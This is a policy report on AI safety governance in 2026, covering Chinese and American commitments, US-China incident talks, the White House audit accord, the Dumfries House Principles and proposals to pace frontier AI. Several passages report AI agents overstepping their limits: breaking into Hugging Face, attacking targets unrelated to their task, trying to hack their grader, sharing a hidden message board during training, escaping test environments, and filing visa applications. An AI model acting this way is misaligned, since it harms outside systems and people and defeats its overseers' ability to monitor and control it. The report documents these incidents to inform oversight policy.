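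The companies themselves disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five developers that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. All five are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek received some of the index's lowest grades for frameworks. The institute did not grade Moonshot, although Moonshot makes the open-weight model that Raschka ranked closest to the frontier.

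Outside tests fill part of the gap. The non-profit SaferAI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals are a weak defence for an open model because users can retrain it to stop refusing, but a model that refuses none of these tasks does not slow down even attackers who lack the skill to retrain it.

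Because GLM-5.2 is open, AISI can download and test it without asking Zhipu, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to look inside the company and may have to accept redactions. However, testers get an open model at the same time as everyone else. If they find a serious danger, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Testers also cannot learn what the company knew before release or what it is training now.

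### What "voluntary" means under state guidance

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the industry alliance. No law required companies to sign the 2024 commitments, but the invitation came from bodies close to their regulator. American companies have felt similar pressure; for example, the White House asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. The link between industry and the state is more explicit in China, and Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives typically follow government priorities.

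State backing could make the promises more reliable than those of Western developers, because a ministry that cared about them would have many ways to enforce them. But companies would then answer to the ministry rather than the public, and foreigners would have little way of knowing what it had asked for. DeepSeek's absence from the second round suggests that signing was not strictly compulsory.

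China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are binding on companies that offer such services to the public in China. Companies must keep prohibited content out of their models' answers. If a service could influence public opinion, they must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public, so they leave much of what the Seoul text covers, such as testing for dangerous abilities during training, to voluntary promises.

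Those promises may become law. Working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer regards as the basis for later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as alternating between control and growth, depending on how strong China thinks its technology and economy are. China has since added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the article creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

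### Are the two sets of promises converging?

Singer sees the 2024 commitments as a step towards Seoul. He argues that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before accepting the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, companies in both countries could put up temporary "scaffolding" until their governments agreed on something permanent. The renewed commitments and the Shanghai framework fit this account fairly well.

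Few Chinese developers signed the Seoul text, and those that had signed did not carry it out. China has also kept building its own institutions. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Domestic commitments can lead to international ones or become a lasting alternative to them.

Sceptics argue that similarly worded commitments are weak evidence of similar practice until somebody checks what companies do. AI Frontiers treats compliance as a key indicator of how seriously China takes safety. If two companies promise red-teaming, one might spend months on it and the other an afternoon, and outsiders could not tell the difference without evidence of the tests. The objection also applies to American companies, since the Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack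 numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

The sceptics have the stronger argument for now. The texts have clearly moved closer, but there is too little evidence about Chinese companies' conduct to show that their practices have too. Some of the convergence may also be for the worse, because several American developers have weakened their promises to stop, the main thing missing from the Chinese text.

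### Official talks in 2026

Governments could supply some of the missing checks. The American and Chinese governments formally discussed AI risks in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no such talks for two years, according to Concordia AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought talks would give the US government valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

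The first round took place in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls, the issue China most wanted to reopen, out of the discussion.

Four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Yet by the end of the Washington summit that week, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

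On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. That would come closest to the checks the sceptics want, although the two sides would be comparing methods, not inspecting each other's models. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not cover testing or confirm that the November dialogue had taken place.

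Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identifies a practical obstacle to such talks. Neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. The people who can judge a model may therefore not be the ones with the power to make promises.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer from either country took part in the talks. The named participants in New York were all officials. The bank JPMorgan lent them a room but did not take part. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, attended the May and September summits, but Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and nothing indicates that he negotiated on safety. On 23 September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system. Bessent had proposed a similar idea to China three days earlier, so Amodei's speech cannot have prompted that proposal.

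Companies may get a role later. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei had reported before the talks that the American side would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The incident channel would need companies' help in any case, because a developer may be the first to know that one of its models has escaped. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was still unclear after the Washington summit what kinds of incident would count. A company would therefore not yet know what to report.

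## The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles of 2026

On 29 September 2026, a few days after the Washington summit with China, President Trump and executives from six American companies signed a two-page text, which he posted online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it that day, so the accord covers today's frontier models despite its title.

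Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. When the White House listed the companies again in December, it named SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX, which Musk also runs, had bought xAI in February 2026. No company had joined or withdrawn. The change of name matters in practice because the accord assigns duties to each company's board of directors, and SpaceX's board also oversees its rocket and satellite businesses.

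### Four layers of checks

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
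2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

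The passage on hacking reflects the events of the summer, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The design closely resembles how large American companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of the board hears from all of them. This makes it harder for one executive to hide a problem. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its model broke into Hugging Face. A board committee that heard directly from an internal safety team might have learned of those concerns in time.

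An accountant compares a company's books with published standards that the company did not write. AI has no equivalent standards, and the accord leaves the signatories to develop them at regular meetings. The second, third and fourth layers all check the first, the company's own controls, so if a company designs lax controls, its auditor could truthfully report that they work as designed. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned could supply common standards, although its founders would be among the companies it judged.

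The four layers also set no risk threshold and omit the central promise made at Seoul, which was to hold back a dangerous model. The company must fix problems, but apparently it may keep training or selling the model while it does so.

On outside checking, however, the accord goes further than some laws. Its signatories have promised to bring in an auditor, and even Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code of practice, accepted this. California requires a large developer only to disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but the state can fine a company that breaks its law.

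### The task force

On 4 October Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for.

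Safety is only part of the task force's job. Clayton said its purpose was to keep the United States in the lead and put the interests of Americans first. It is also supposed to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026) and reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). It may be a useful place to settle arguments inside the government, but it is not an inspectorate.

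An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman said, and the incident prompted the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the task force had told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

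The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned the President's council of science advisers to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end around 12 February 2027.

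### The dates agreed in December

The September text set no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and that evening the White House published the dates they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team must be |
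| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and whether anyone else will see the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Which areas the controls must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors that will check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

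The White House itself used the word "aim" in the last row, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Some press reports presented the aim as a firm deadline for setting up the committees. Under the White House's wording, a company whose committee first met in March would have missed the aim but not quite broken a promise.

The gap in the third row is more serious. The controls are to monitor models "around critical areas", but the companies and the government have not fully defined those areas, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's. The September text gives hacking, biology and chemistry as examples. A company could reasonably conclude that AI that speeds up AI research is not on the list. The science advisers' study might eventually define the critical areas.

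The dates also come in an awkward order. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committee may then review compliance on the day those standards take effect. At its first meeting, the committee will probably confirm that the company has a team and an auditor, but it can hardly confirm that the controls work. The task force's report on what the government should do would arrive about two weeks later.

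Even so, specific dates are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. At least eight of the twenty signatories missed the one date in the Seoul commitments, and everyone could see which ones. By January 2027 it should be similarly clear which of the six companies have hired an auditor, provided they announce it.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which ordinarily means that the companies ought to keep their promises because they made them. The same is true of any public promise, so calling the accord binding does not strengthen the obligation. Five of the six companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised then. The moral obligation evidently influenced some companies more than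 others.

A moral obligation could still have some force if breaking it had consequences. The White House announced no penalty in September. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December it was still unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, yet it calls the deadlines "binding". Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), is more accurate.

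The most likely penalty for not complying is political. The government had already interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models that year, so a developer might well hire an auditor to stay on good terms with it. But this incentive works only while the President cares whether companies comply, and Trump's remarks did not suggest that he would be demanding. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also said, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," although the accord's third layer depends on someone doing that.

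Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who use AI for harm, but they would have little reason to pursue a company that had merely skipped an audit. He did not mention the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive the public and whose chairman is on the task force. The FTC could treat a false claim to have hired an auditor as deception, but a company that openly missed the deadline would not have deceived anyone.

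### Support, criticism and the case for liability

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, also thinks self-regulation can be effective, but argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that safety and public trust will require companies to work with others, including the government.

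Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this approach. Pascal told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm that unsafe decisions now do to Americans. The argument for liability is that companies have a reason to prevent damage if they must pay for it, whether or not an official is watching. The accord gives injured people no new right to compensation.

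Courts may impose some liability anyway. Plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law through the Hugging Face break-in, and argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball points out that it is hard to assess who is liable without concrete rules. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe. The regulation Pascal calls for would help to address these limits.

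Members of Congress have drafted rules for frontier AI but have not passed them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint that week, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Trump opposes legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the signing that consensus was "elusive" and that the House's earlier proposals were obsolete. The accord gives both of them a reason to wait, but Congress was already at an impasse before the signing, so the accord has probably not delayed much. It may be more important as a draft for legislation. Its text allows for turning the measures into law, and a bill could copy the four layers almost unchanged. Legislators would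 still have to write the harder parts, which are the standard that auditors apply, the regulator that reads their reports, and the penalty. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Bill Gates has already urged legislators to create a separate AI regulator.

### Ten principles from Dumfries House

On 4 December, the day after the companies agreed their dates in Washington, some of them were represented at Buckingham Palace for a different text. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with the participants in confidential talks, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The Dumfries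 House Principles, slightly reworded, are:

1. Human progress depends on AI.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. People and the environment must come first, with AI in their service.
4. Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
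8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

A developer is unlikely to reject any of these or to clearly violate the second. Under the document, developers should also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). But the ten headings do not specify how prudent a developer must be, or what it should do if it cannot make a model safe.

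Each principle comes with "practical implications", some of which are more definite. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). An outsider could check whether people can do this, but the duty would fall mainly on hospitals, courts and schools that use AI, which have not made any commitments.

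The principles set no deadlines, but it would be unfair to fault them for this because their publisher did not intend them as regulation. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about how people want to live. Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and threats to encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

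### Whether the companies signed

Press reports give the impression that large technology companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. According to LaCasse, the BBC named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that large technology firms "agreed to" the text.

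The Ditchley Foundation refers to "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and to people who "contributed" to the principles, but does not mention a signature. The King's charity uses similar language in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), thanking those who attended the summit and contributed. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories, despite the word "agreed" in its headline.

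The foundation's description is almost certainly right. It ran the talks and published the text, and if six of the world's largest technology companies had signed, it would have had good reason to announce it. The White House accord, by contrast, came with a page of signatures.

What anyone can fairly ask of a company depends on whether it publicly welcomed the principles or only took part in the talks. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said in the foundation's announcement, "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles". If OpenAI later acted against them, critics could quote that statement. Amazon sent a participant to the confidential talks, where the King acknowledged there was "on occasion, disagreement". That person may have argued against half the text, and Amazon's presence at a reception does not commit it to any of the ten principles.

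A more demanding text may follow. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, wants to use the presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester that November. According to Thesis9's account of a Politico report, Burnham has also warned that the technology is moving too fast to wait until November.

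## The developers' call to pace AI development

The White House accord set no limit on how capable AI models may become or how quickly. During 2026, many of the people who build the models argued publicly that no company could set such a limit alone. They wanted the means to pace AI, that is, to limit how fast its capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

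### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement in which employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that companies and countries would need to pace the most advanced automated AI research. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They add that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

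The statement's website, dated July 2026, shows 1,171 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134 for July, so more people presumably signed after the launch. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. An employee's signature does not commit the employer, and the comments some signatories added are explicitly personal. Still, the views of a chief executive and chief scientists are hard to treat as unrelated to those of their companies.

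In July the signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for an immediate slowdown, which is why people with quite different expectations could sign. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, the former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball, explaining that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it was that summer. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%.

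John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Most of what has happened since July has been closer to his suggestion than to the request in the statement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July the public also learned that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cyber test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. OpenAI then discovered that models in training had been able to access what amounted to a shared message board for months.

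The incident made some people want more than the option of slowing down. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, quoted each company's earlier promise to stop in dangerous circumstances, and told them to keep those promises. The Anthropic promise he quoted dated from 2023, and the company had replaced it in February. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the danger was now great enough for a single company to stop, because that would make it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

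### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but with no better aims, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Pachocki's other reason for hoping for a slowdown was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had been speeding up progress drastically since about the summer. His own company, OpenAI, had described the same trend four days earlier. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its AI agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

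Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
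3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied on this kind of access. The other two steps depend on the first, because a company that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have too.

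In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. In his view, studying them to prevent future dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

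Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that day that "we need to pace the frontier". He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalls that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also voiced support within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and Washington then "called it a hoax". That was a bad start for the second step, which the companies need the government's help to carry out.

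### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. The main difficulty is competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for three months, their customers would wait longer for a better product, and none of the three could win business by releasing one sooner. The Sherman Act makes no exception for good intentions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

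A pacing agreement would also require companies to tell one another about their training plans, so that each could trust the rest. Regulators tend to distrust such private exchanges between competitors because the same information would help the companies run a cartel.

Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself or publicly calling on others to do so. A law requiring every developer to wait would also avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than a private agreement. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests a middle option modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

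Hammond wants a consortium with narrow exemptions. Its members could share safety practices, report incidents, pay for an independent body to test models, and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays, but they could not discuss prices. The exemptions might not protect them from European competition law, and Hammond defers the question of China.

Antitrust risk is a real obstacle to an agreement among developers, but not the only one. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to accept the same one. An antitrust exemption would let the companies negotiate, but they would still have to agree on what level of capability is too high.

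### The November sequel

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
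3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. A model that reaches certain levels of capability cannot go further in training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second and fifth elements would let a government enforce the promise to stop, which companies made in Seoul and several have since weakened. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks a company that complies with the federal law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

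The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would matter more as AI research speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about a third, but it would triple a one-month cycle.

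Much depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that none of them met that threshold.

The sequel covers international coordination briefly. Amodei praises the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September, but still wants the United States to hold firm on export controls. China wants those controls loosened, so the two aims may be hard to pursue together.

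### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin sets out its two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

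They propose measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and the text has *N* of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026) had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. He thinks much of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

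Perplexity is attractive because it is one number that any developer can calculate. Companies would have to use the same test text and make sure that no model had trained on it. More seriously, the score mainly tracks pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Hammond argued in August that recent advances in mathematics and hacking had come mostly from later stages. If so, a model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

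Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it without permission. Amodei's proposals are more specific on the last two points because he wants a government to have the power to block a model.

### What the companies have carried out

| Measure | Company | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
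| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | At work |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI | Promised in September |
| Pause in training and testing the most capable models | OpenAI | Took place in September, after an agent escaped its test environment |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | From November until January at the earliest |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | 14 days, as an experiment |
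| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Shared limit on capability | All developers | Proposed, with no level set |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved, according to Parekh. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the training delay. He explained that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

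These measures restrain different things. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause that keeps new models from the public. This helps against misuse, but Anthropic's own researchers could still use the models to build the next ones. Only the 14-day wait directly addresses that internal use, and safety and security teams can use a new model during it.

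In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the median delay each measure would cause. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

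The figures are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that the delay in training, which attracted much of the attention, slows AI less than the two-week rule.

Both companies have nevertheless accepted delays that the usual account of competition would not predict. In February Anthropic declined to promise costly safeguards unless its rivals adopted them too, yet in November it accepted a delay without waiting for others to do the same. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a lot when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Anthropic calls its steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and it can end them at any time.

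### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the companies should not set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry shape the rules that will govern it, and argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the company collapsed in scandal. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employee at the next desk earns, many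 will eventually apply for that employee's job.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are unpaid and sometimes critical, which counters the suspicion that embedded evaluators will approve whatever they see. But Anthropic can still end METR's access, so the point about authority stands.

Amodei and Karpf agree more about government authority than Karpf's article suggests. In September, Amodei already wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and the sequel, which appeared after Karpf's article, adds licensed testers and a power to block training. The remaining question is who should write the law. Karpf relays a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable. Legislators can use Amodei's draft as one submission among many, and they would be wise to bear in mind that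 it comes from a company that already does some of what it wants to make compulsory.

### Whether the plan demands enough

Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress, including letting states go further and preserving liability, but he disagrees with the strategy behind it. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

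In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, other companies that reach that standard will still be unsafe, and they will have gone faster in the meantime. He also complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so the United States could not slow down for that long without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could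 without falling behind.

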